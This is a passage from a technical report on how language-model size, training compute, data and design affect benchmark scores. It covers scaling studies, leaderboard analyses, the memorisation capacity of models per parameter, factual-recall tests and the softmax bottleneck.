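| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6T-A49B | 33T | 90.1 | 53.9 | 92.6 | 64.5 |

On every test in the table, Qwen3's dense models gain fewer points per tenfold increase in parameters above 4B than below it. The gain shrinks only a little on SuperGPQA, from 16 points to 13, but it falls from 24 to 12 on MMLU, from 26 to 8 on MATH, and from 34 to 6 on GSM8K. The 4B model already scores 88% on GSM8K, which leaves little room for improvement. MATH scores had plenty of room to rise, yet the 8B, 14B and 32B models score within about a point of one another.

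The 235B model scores 10 points higher on MATH than the 32B model, so the apparent plateau among the smaller models was not a ceiling. The 235B model is a mixture of experts with seven times as many total parameters as the 32B model but fewer active ones, so their relative size depends on which parameters are counted. The Qwen team estimates that its sparse base models match dense ones with five times as many active parameters. By that estimate, the 235B model is comparable to a dense model with about 110 billion parameters, and the MATH gain from 32B is 19 points per tenfold increase in size, more than twice the rate between 4B and 32B.

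Gemma 3 shows how unequal training data can distort the comparison. Between 4B and 27B, its MATH score rises by 31 points per tenfold increase in size, nearly four times Qwen3's rate over a similar range. But the 27B model also trained on 3.5 times as many tokens as the 4B, and it still scores slightly below Qwen3's 4B model. Gemma's faster gain comes from its small models' lower scores and its large models' extra training data, not from a greater effect of parameters.

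*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports a stricter experiment, in which models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters all train on 250 billion tokens of text. Scores on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU, rise from 26.4% at 71 million active parameters to 49.7% at 874 million and 57.8% at 3 billion. The gain per tenfold increase in active parameters falls from 21 points to 15, so diminishing returns on this kind of test begin well below the sizes most people argue about.

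DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 5.6 times as many total parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 3.8 times as many active ones, and the two were trained on almost the same amount of text. Size made by far the largest difference to the recall of specific facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions without answer options, Pro scored 55.2% and Flash 30.1%. On FACTS Parametric, another test of recall, they scored 62.6% and 33.9%. Pro's odds of a right answer were about three times Flash's on both tests. On MATH its odds were only about a third higher, and on two other mathematics tests, MGSM and CMath, Pro scored lower than Flash.

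DeepSeek's next model helps to separate the effects of size and data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network, trained on 45 trillion tokens with a new architecture and better-curated data. The model matched or beat the 1.6-trillion-parameter Pro on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and two coding tests, but its 42.3% on SimpleQA Verified was roughly halfway between the scores of V4-Flash and Pro. Better data and design made up for a threefold difference in size on several tests of reasoning and general knowledge, but not on obscure facts. The comparison slightly favours V4.1-Flash, which has another 196 billion parameters in lookup tables designed to take over some of the memorising.

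How much scores rise with size seems to depend partly on a test's difficulty, as well as on whether it tests knowledge or reasoning. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, V4-Pro beat V4-Flash by only 0.6 points, with both near 87%. On the newer Extra Hard version, the lead was 4.4 points. Gemma 4's post-trained models gain at an increasing rate on the Extra Hard version, with 38, 47 and then 52 points per tenfold increase in effective parameters between 2.3B and 31B. Harder knowledge tests show a similar pattern. On *Encyclo-K* (2025), which combines textbook statements into new questions, Qwen3's reasoning models gain 9 points per tenfold increase from 0.6B to 4B and 15 from 4B to 32B, while the MMLU gain halves over that second range.

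The gap between smaller and larger models also depends on the answer format. *From Small to Large* (2026) pairs a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers and tests them on medical questions. The larger model leads by an average of 8.7 points in multiple choice and 13.4 points when the models answer without seeing the options. Guessing accounts for some of the difference, since on four-option questions it would shrink a 13-point lead to about 10.

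### Nine open models on Japanese financial exams

In their November 2026 study, Sugiura and colleagues tested models on 321 questions from Japanese financial exams. The exams were held between May and August 2026, after every training cutoff the developers reported. Across nine open models, total parameter count and overall score had a correlation of 0.82, so size accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in score. But with only nine models, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.34 to 0.96, and several of the models share a developer.

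They name two exceptions. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.4%, against 79.9% for Kimi K3, although the two are the same size. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 more post-training, so comparing them isolates the effect of post-training better than most comparisons do. The gain came from four of the six exams. Scores barely changed on the exam for tax accountants, the hardest of the six for nearly every model (48.3% for K3 and 48.1% for K3.1 Pro). The other exception is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 73.1% and beat three models with about twice as many parameters (MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 62.1%, Kimi K2.6 at 59.1% and Mistral Large 4 at 58.2%). Those three come from different developers or older generations, and size is a weaker guide to scores in such comparisons.

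Size probably matters on these exams because most of the errors come from missing knowledge. Models often stated the purpose of a law correctly but couldn't list its requirements. An AI grader sorted the failed answers by their first serious mistake, and one of the researchers checked 30 of its labels and agreed with 26. All four disagreements were about whether a mistake was in knowledge or reasoning, so that distinction is the least certain part of the result. Some failures had little to do with either. Five open models, including Mistral Large 4 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, sometimes ran out of tokens while reasoning and never gave an answer.

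Without a terminal or web access, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trailed Kimi K3 by nearly 7 points. With both, it rose to 91.5%, just above K3 at 91.0%. One would expect this if much of K3's lead consisted of facts that a smaller model can look up.

### Whether extra parameters can harm reasoning

So far, extra parameters have at worst added little. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can be too large to reason well. They trained small models from scratch using only facts of the form "A is the father of B", drawn from a network of such facts. They then tested the models on facts that were not in the training set but followed from it. For example, if A is the father of B and B is the father of C, then A is the grandfather of C. Each question had ten options, and the models had to choose one without writing out any reasoning.

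On a real network of 310,116 facts, larger models always fitted the training data better. After long training, however, loss on unseen facts first fell with model size and then rose. The larger models had overfitted, memorising the training facts at the expense of the rules connecting them.

The harm depends on how long training continues. Wang and colleagues define the optimal size as the size of the smallest model that can come close to the best achievable loss at any point in training. A larger model can reach the same loss if its developer stops training in time. In most of their experiments on artificial networks, the models trained for 10,000 steps of 1,024 facts each. On a network the size of the real one, that would be about 33 passes through the data.

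They also found that the optimal size grows in proportion to the network's complexity, at about 124 parameters per bit of what they call graph search entropy. This measures how many routes a search through the facts could take. The line fitted to the artificial networks explained 85% of the variation in optimal size and came close to predicting the optimum for the real network.

Little of this carries over to the models in the tables above. The clearest results come from facts written as random numbers, which remove the clues that ordinary words provide. The trends were noisier with English sentences. Real models can also write out intermediate steps, which changes what they need to work out internally. And a developer with trillions of tokens of varied text seldom trains an oversized model on the same small set of facts dozens of times.

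The base-model scores don't show such harm either. Qwen3's GPQA score falls from 44.4% at 8B to 39.9% at 14B, then rises to 49.5% at 32B. The drop amounts to only nine answers, and chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it is weak evidence of a U-shaped trend.

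## Why size predicts less when families and years are mixed

Public leaderboards rank models from many developers and several years together, and a large model often ranks below a much smaller one. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who has led Cohere's research lab, used such reversals to argue against scaling in her 2025 essay "On the Slow Death of Scaling". According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a commentary on the essay, Hooker's main examples are Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters.

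In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) accepted that scaling had brought large gains but argued that data quality, training methods and architecture determine how much performance a given amount of computation yields. All three were improving quickly, so size alone had become an unreliable predictor of performance.

Hooker supported this with the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the company Hugging Face tested thousands of open models in the same way until March 2025. Hooker tracked the best score any model under 13 billion parameters had reached by each date and marked every larger model that scored below it. The number of marked models grew over two years.

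### What a small model's win can show

Llama 3 8B's win shows that a model doesn't need 180 billion parameters to match Falcon's score, but it doesn't show how well a model of that size would do with Llama 3's training data. Size still helped within the next Llama generation, where the 70B model clearly beat the 8B model on BeyondBench.

A small new model may also have used about as much training compute as a large old one. Llama 2 70B trained on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion, using about 8.4 × 10²³ and 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs respectively. The two models score about the same, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) point out in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. A chart of scores against parameters shows the small model catching up with one almost nine times its size, but a chart of scores against compute puts the two models close together.

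The leaderboard trend has a different weakness, because it compares the best small model so far with every large one. That best score can only rise, and it rises faster when people submit more small models. Suppose small models average 50% and large ones 60%, both with a standard deviation of 10 points. After ten small models, the expected best score is about 65%, which beats 70% of the large models. After a thousand, it is about 82%, which beats 99% of them, even though the average large model is still 10 points better than the average small one.

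Hooker's evidence shows that parameter count is a poor way to choose between models of different ages, but not that added parameters have stopped helping. In a 2025 lecture, *The changing space of optimization*, Hooker acknowledged that the largest models clearly rank higher on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers.

### The best score at a given training budget

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked how high a score post-training can reach with a given pretraining budget, which is closer to what a developer would ask. They combined about 5,000 existing leaderboard results with results from more than 2,000 models they tested themselves, covering releases from 2022 to March 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models stay below at each level of pretraining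 compute. They call this curve the capability boundary.

Zhang and colleagues chose the 98th percentile over the maximum because the maximum depends on how many attempts people have made and can be set by one odd model. A derivative of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH. The next-best model built on the same base scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but such an outlier may come from overfitting to the benchmark or from leaked questions.

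They fitted the curve with a penalty 49 times as large for a model that scores above it as for one that scores the same distance below. This pushes the curve up to the top edge of the data while letting a few models exceed it. The curve is the S-shape described earlier, with the logarithm of compute as its input. A more flexible curve did not predict the scores of later models any better.

| Benchmark | Main content | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOPs | Stable for later models? | Gain from post-training |
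|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 82.8% | Mostly | Large |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Yes | Small |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% | No | Large |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Yes | Small |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 53.5% | Yes | Small |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 56.3% | Yes | Small |

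A test of the curve's stability over time split the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, and used each period's curve to predict the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many later models scored above the earliest period's curve.

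This measure is better at detecting a boundary that has moved up than one that was too high from the start. At most 100% of models can fall below the curve, so even a curve drawn far too high has an error of only 2 points. This helps explain why even a flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a set of models themselves, including some released in the year after the leaderboard closed, which extends the check to a longer period. Nearly all of these models' scores still fell below the old boundaries. The main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5, where the boundary had risen mostly for models with a lot of pretraining compute and hardly at all for those with little.

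#### Thirteen billion parameters, then and now

In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues related the boundary to parameter count and release date. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on MATH Level 5 rose from 0.03 at the start of the data to 0.94 at the end, close to a perfect score. On MMLU-Pro, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.52.

The 30-fold rise in the mathematics score came with a much larger training budget. Llama 2 13B trained on 2 trillion tokens and Qwen3 14B on 36 trillion, so the newer model used about 19 times as much compute at almost the same size. A 13B model needs roughly 13 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁴ FLOPs. At that budget, the table's boundary for MMLU-Pro, which pools all the years, is 56%, close to the 52% for recent 13B models. For MATH Level 5, the pooled boundary is 54% and the figure for recent 13B models is 94%. The two figures should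 differ on a test where the boundary keeps moving, because pooling the years averages old methods with new.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowledge-heavy tests remain limited by scale. Their estimates support this in percentage points but not in log-odds, where the coefficient on size in the latest period is 0.76 for MATH Level 5 and only 0.47 for MMLU-Pro. If these are effects per unit of the natural logarithm, as the notation suggests, a tenfold increase in parameters would raise the boundary from 94% to 99% on MATH Level 5 and from 52% to 76% on MMLU-Pro. The percentage-point gain is larger on MMLU-Pro largely because the MATH Level 5 boundary is already close to 100%.

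The 52% also applies only to the leaderboard, where models choose an MMLU-Pro option without first writing out their reasoning. Small models therefore can't make up for weaker recall with longer reasoning, and the leaderboard may exaggerate the advantage of size. K2-Horizon's 7B model scored 75.7% under its developer's own procedure.

Zhang and colleagues also redrew Hooker's chart for each benchmark. The best small model beat many large ones on MATH Level 5 but fewer on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Hooker had used the leaderboard's first version, whose older tests were closer to saturation. By the third of four periods in that version, MMLU was the only test on which extra compute still clearly raised the boundary.

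#### Base models and the boundary

Comparing base models with the post-trained boundary gives direct evidence on whether pretraining sets a ceiling. At equal compute, base models scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. When Zhang and colleagues paired each base model with its best post-trained descendant, the gains were also largest on those two tests, across the whole range of compute.

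Post-training added little to scores on BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, though both test reasoning, so the pattern is not simply one of knowledge against reasoning. On MuSR, larger base models did not clearly outscore smaller ones, but larger post-trained models did, so a base model's score may not show an advantage that appears only after further training.

A base model trained with more compute often scored below one trained with less, while the upper boundary of post-trained models' scores rose much more steadily. This is partly because the boundary takes the best results from many attempts, which makes it smoother than a line through single base models. The leaderboard analysis included 633 models built on Llama 3 8B.

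The boundary describes what people have done, which may fall short of what a base model allows. Outside developers make hundreds of attempts to improve a popular base model but may make only three for an unpopular one. A rare but better method could score above the boundary without shifting the 98th percentile. Distillation from a stronger model can also raise a score. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the boundary as a planning estimate that needs updating and don't claim that compute alone causes it.

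### Practice for the test

Newer models may do better at equal compute because their developers have prepared them for the kinds of questions in benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer text to the pretraining data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results in small trials. This differs from cheating with leaked questions.

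They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = *r* + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*

Here *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is pretraining compute, and *c* is the point where models start to beat chance. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

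The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved greatly and the newer ones only a little, which left a difference of half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero.

The researchers also created the advantage on purpose by giving the extra training only to some copies of the older models. Those copies scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the originals without it. The difference disappeared again when both groups then received the full training.

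The newer models' lead on MMLU is more likely to come from practice at multiple choice than from memorised questions. The science test ARC and the common-sense test HellaSwag are usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer, without listing the options. Newer models had no advantage under this procedure. When the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Removing the lettered options from MMLU cut the newer models' lead there from 7 points to less than 1. Memorised MMLU questions would not explain a lead on rewritten ARC questions.

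This also helps explain why size predicts scores so poorly across families. Among the older models, a straight line through the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores. After the models were trained on 64,000 practice questions, it explained 95%. Much of the apparent difference in quality between families came from how well they had been prepared for the test. Qwen 1.5, for instance, had clearly outscored Llama 2 and Pythia at equal compute, but after identical training all three followed nearly the same line.

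The result is less clear for mathematics. A model can learn to pick an answer letter from a few thousand examples without learning any new facts, but 600,000 worked problems may teach it to solve arithmetic word problems. If so, the newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K reflected a real difference in skill, which the older models then made up with little extra training. The causal argument also assumes that training on this material after pretraining has the same effect as mixing similar material into pretraining, and that every model received enough of it to stop improving.

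The training settings do not seem to have favoured the older models. Trying five learning rates on MMLU and keeping the best one for each newer model moved the newer models only from an estimated half a point behind the older ones to half a point ahead.

### Dividing the credit among 809 models

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much each influence contributes. They collected MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, corrected them for guessing, and converted them to log-odds. With a regression, they modeled each result as the sum of effects from training compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder for the individual model. They interpret the period effect as progress shared by all developers and the developer effect as a proprietary advantage, or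 "secret sauce".

A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, so the other effects can be converted into equivalent amounts of compute. At equal compute, models from the last period scored 0.69 higher than those from the first, which makes shared progress worth 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute. By the same method, the developer effect was worth 2.3 times as much compute for DeepSeek and about 61 times as much for Microsoft, relative to small developers. Even within one developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th to get the same score.

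Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among 122 models from ten major developers. Developer effects explained between 14% and 34%, and shared progress between 3% and 10%, depending on the sample. The largest share in the full sample, 47%, was specific to individual models, and nobody knows how much of that reflects better methods rather than noise or specialised fine-tuning.

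Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the top of the ranking to compute. Their main example compares Llama 2 70B with OpenAI's closed GPT-4.5, whose compute figure is an outside estimate. When they repeated the analysis without such estimates, the open model DeepSeek V3 ranked first, and they again found that compute contributed most.

That second result depends on how they count the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. They put V3's training compute at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOPs, which matches its 671 billion total parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. But V3 uses only 37 billion parameters per token, and counting only those gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. If log-odds rise with compute at the rate they estimate, the growth in compute since Llama 2 70B would then explain about 0.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds, instead of 1.5. DeepSeek would also look much more efficient than a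 factor of 2.3 suggests.

The compute needed for scores below the top fell quickly. Among major developers, the smallest amount that reached a corrected score of 15% shrank 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Minitron's listed compute covers only the training of the 4B model on about 100 billion tokens. It leaves out the pretraining of the 15-billion-parameter model that Nvidia cut down and then distilled into the smaller one.

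Returns to compute may be diminishing. Among the 61 major-developer models with below-median compute, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 1.10, compared with 0.47 among the 61 above the median. From a starting score of 50%, those gains would lead to 75% and 61%. A test's upper limit should not cause this difference, because log-odds already allow for it. But errors in the compute figures would flatten the slope, and the largest models are the ones with mixture-of-experts designs and compute figures estimated by outsiders. The analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which now hold most of the top positions.

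### What design details add to size and data

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, looked for the design choices behind such differences. They catalogued 92 open base models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They recorded each model's architecture and the mix of web pages, code, books and other text in its training data. Many developers don't publish that mix, so the researchers also had each model write thousands of texts from an empty prompt and used them to roughly estimate what its training data contained.

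They then trained a program to predict benchmark scores, first from parameters and training tokens alone and then with selected design details added. The errors below are in percentage points, and the first column shows the error from guessing the median score.

| Benchmark | Median guess | Size and tokens | With design details |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
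| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

Design details cut the error that remained after accounting for size and tokens by 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark. On MMLU, size and tokens had already removed about two-thirds of the original error, and design details removed only another half a point. The details mattered more on LAMBADA and HumanEval, which depend more on a particular kind of text. The best compromise between language and programming scores came when code made up 15% to 25% of the data. Models with more code tended to do worse on language tasks.

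These are correlations among models that differ in many ways at once, so they can suggest experiments but not replace them. The prediction method groups models with similar features, which suits comparisons within the observed range but makes it unreliable for models larger than those observed. Liu and colleagues also excluded mixture-of-experts models, the design of most large open releases in 2026.

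### Why the estimates differ

All these studies find that scale matters, but their estimates of how much variation it explains range from a third to 95%. The highest estimate comes from base models given identical practice, which removes most differences in post-training and preparation. The lowest comes from 809 models that include many specialised fine-tunes. Compute also explains more of the variation when the models in a sample differ more in compute. Neither figure measures how many points the next tenfold increase in compute would add.

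Fine-tunes also make a sample look larger than it is. Mertens and colleagues traced 770 of their leaderboard entries to 211 base models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) allowed for such overlap in *AI Cartography*, an analysis of more than 4,000 leaderboard models. They linked about 40% of the variation in scores to size and about 9% to who had submitted the model.

They also measured how consistently size helped across benchmarks, contributors and types of model. The reliability of the average slope was 0.53, where 1 means the slope is the same everywhere. By their formula, the slope varied between contexts by almost as much as its average. But the reliability was 0.97 for the general ability that all six benchmarks share, so a larger model is very likely to be better overall, even though its lead on any one test is hard to predict.

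The most important disagreement seems to be about progress over time. Mertens and colleagues find that shared progress had the same effect on MMLU-Pro as using 7.5 times as much compute, whereas Zhang and colleagues find that the boundary on the same test barely moved. The dates they use largely explain the difference. In the 809-model regression, the whole gain appears between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the second, which ended in June 2024, with no further gain in the third. Zhang and colleagues put everything up to June 2024 in their first period, so their test of stability starts after the gain.

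The jump also falls around November 2023, when developers began to prepare base models for benchmark tasks, according to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. Some of what Mertens and colleagues count as technical progress may therefore be practice at multiple-choice questions. Their regression can't separate the two, because both raise scores at equal compute. Giving every model the same training before the test could separate them, but the newest of the 56 models that received such training dates from June 2024.

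## Why small models stop improving

Zhang and colleagues found that at a fixed size of 13 billion parameters, newer models have gained much more on MATH Level 5 than on the knowledge-heavy MMLU-Pro. The simplest explanation is that each fact takes up space in a model's parameters, and a small model runs out. Researchers have also traced the plateaus of small models to the layer that produces token probabilities, and to the damage that fine-tuning can do after very long pretraining.

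### How many facts fit in a model

Information theory measures a fact by how many alternatives it rules out. Naming one of 256 equally likely cities takes 8 bits, because 2⁸ is 256. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this measure to test how much a model can store. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained models from scratch on short biographies containing these details. A birth date had 67,200 possible values, so it took about 16 bits. The other four details and a pronoun bring the total to about 48 bits per person, not counting the name. Because the details are random, a model can't infer them and has to store them.

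The researchers calculated the fewest bits a model would need to recall the details as accurately as it did, then divided that number by the model's parameter count. The result was about 2 bits per parameter across many model sizes and several architectures when training presented each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 presentations, it fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Common facts easily exceed 1,000 presentations in real training, since one pass over a large web collection might present the capital of the United States a million times, but obscure facts may never reach 100.

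In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure by training GPT-style models on random sequences of tokens, which a model can predict only by memorising them. They measured how much a model had memorised by how many fewer bits were needed to store the sequences when using its predictions. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

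*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same method on very small models, the smallest of which stored fewer than 5,000 bits. It reports that its models stored about 0.8 bits per parameter, which could be less than the maximum their architecture allows.

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 25 billion bits |
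| Biographies, 1,000 presentations, Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 14 billion bits |
| Biographies, 100 presentations, Allen-Zhu and Li | 1 | 7 billion bits |
| Random tokens, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 5.6 billion bits |
| Biographies, parameters rounded to 4 bits after training, Allen-Zhu and Li | 0.7 | 4.9 billion bits |

Fourteen billion bits would hold the details of nearly 300 million of the invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is also more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They estimate that these contain no more than 20.5 billion words, so their comparison relies on an unmeasured judgement that a word carries less than 0.7 bits of knowledge on average.

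Every row assumes that capacity keeps growing in proportion to size. For random tokens this is a long extrapolation, because the largest model for which Morris and colleagues list a measurement has 6.9 million parameters, about a thousandth of 7 billion. The table also assumes that all of a model's capacity goes to storing the facts being counted, whereas a real model also has to learn grammar, programming and much else from text of mixed quality. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk for every useful one, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. When models were trained on each fact 1,000 times, the reduction was only a factor of 1.3. Putting a special token in front of the useful text cut the twentyfold reduction to twofold, so developers may be able to fit more knowledge into a small model by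 labelling each document with its source.

Even by the most generous estimate, a small model can store very little compared with the size of its training text. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of the size of that text.

### Factual recall in released models

If storage limits recall, larger models should know more facts regardless of who trained them. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested this with 1,400 short questions, such as the founding year of a museum or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li removed 89 questions that were ambiguous or faulty. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points to the score. Size explained 91% of the variation in scores, whereas Mertens and colleagues attributed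 32% of the variation on MMLU-Pro to training compute.

The sixteen-point gain from ten times the storage understates how many more facts a model learns. The test divides its questions about evenly among seven bands of obscurity, but in the world rare facts vastly outnumber common ones. A model could therefore store ten times as many facts and answer only about one more band of questions.

Small models stall in the third and fourth difficulty bands, where a tenfold increase in size adds 28 and 30 points. The same increase adds only 7 points in the easiest band, where most models already do well, and 2 points in the hardest, where nearly all do badly. Models under 1 billion parameters score near zero in the third band, while the best large ones reach 97%.

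The close fit with size is partly built into the test. Li sorted the questions into bands using six models of increasing size. A question went into the fourth band, for example, if Qwen3 235B could answer it and Qwen3 32B could not. Li dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller model of the six got right and a larger one got wrong. Most of the 93 models were not used in this selection, so it can't account for the whole pattern, but it probably makes the relationship look closer than it is.

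Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in recall, while active parameters explained only 41%. Allen-Zhu and Li found something similar in their experiments with biographies. Their model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet a dense model with the same total number of parameters stored only 1.3 times as much. Adding experts therefore gives a model more room for facts, even though each token uses only a few of them.

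Li also checked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores rose by 0.13 points a month at equal size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. If capability per parameter doubled every three and a half months, as a popular estimate called the Densing Law holds, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. The data clearly rule out that rate for obscure facts, but they don't rule out slower progress. The top of the interval is about 4 points a year, as much as a model would gain from becoming 1.8 times larger.

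*AA-Omniscience* provides a check that doesn't depend on a series of models built at increasing sizes. For it, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used an AI system to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in law, health, software and other fields. The models had no tools or answer options and were told to decline any question they weren't sure about. Among open models, accuracy rose clearly with parameter count.

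The benchmark's main score tracked size less closely. It is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero. A model that gets 30% right and 60% wrong scores −30, while one that gets 20% right, 20% wrong and declines the rest scores 0. Llama 3.1 405B beat larger Kimi K2 models on this measure because it guessed less often, according to Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 also outscored models of similar or larger size. Small models can apparently learn to recognise which questions they can't answer, even when they lack the capacity to store the answers.

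The highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 39% when the benchmark launched in November 2025. It is 68% on v1.1, an October 2026 update that removed saturated questions. The leaders are closed models of undisclosed size, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the gain came from added parameters.

### What looking things up changes

A search tool can supply facts that a smaller model has no room to store, as it seems to have done for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the Japanese financial exams.

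A model still needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP" that clearly refers to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that has never learned the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead and find nothing useful. A model also has to search when it lacks the answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge but few false answers may suit work with tools, because an overconfident model is more likely to answer from memory.

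Developers normally run tests such as MMLU-Pro without a search tool, so retrieval improves the usefulness of small models more than their scores on these tests.

### The softmax bottleneck

A small model can also lose accuracy in the last step of its computation. By then it has turned the preceding text into a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's hidden width. An output matrix contains a list of *d* numbers for every token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies that token's list by the text's list entry by entry and adds up the products. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

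These scores can be arranged in a table with a row for every possible context and a column for every token. If the table has 50,000 columns but the hidden width *d* is 500, only 500 columns can vary independently, and the rest are fixed combinations of those. The table's rank is therefore at most *d*. If the true probabilities require a higher rank, no amount of training will let the model match them exactly in every context, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck.

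The limit is easy to see in a model with a width of one, which represents each context as a single number. Suppose the output values for "cat", "dog" and "fish" are 1, 0 and −1. The model scores each word by multiplying its output value by the context's number, so "cat" scores highest if that number is positive and "fish" does if it is negative. "Dog" can never score higher than both, even after "The puppy grew into a". With a width of two, each of the three words can score highest in some context. Real models are far wider, so the limit affects them through small errors in many probabilities.

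*Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) looked for these effects in Pythia, an older family of open models, all trained on 300 billion tokens, with public checkpoints from throughout training. In the models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss fell for most of training and then rose. The small models' final losses were on average 8% higher than predicted by a curve fitted to the larger models. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy on SciQ, a science test, fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at its last.

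Around the time the loss rose, the smallest models also changed internally. Their final lists of numbers became much more alike across contexts, which researchers call degenerate representations. At first, the output matrix used its *d* directions more and more equally, as though the model needed its full width, but then a single direction abruptly became dominant.

Godey and colleagues also tested the output layer by itself, because coinciding changes don't prove that its narrowness caused the decline. They trained new output matrices of limited rank for several larger models and kept everything else fixed. Predictions became noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. This shows that a narrow output layer can hurt an otherwise good model, but not that it made the Pythia models get worse late in training. Also, the loss rose in models of up to 410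 million parameters, but the degenerate representations appeared in the last layer only in models of 160 million or fewer.

Most models with 1 to 10 billion parameters are well above the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B has a width of 2,048, and Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096. These models may still lose a little accuracy, because Godey and colleagues needed 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions to reproduce almost exactly how often each token follows another in real text. But they also found that loss grows slowly as this error increases, and that a width of 1,000 to 2,000 already halved the error.

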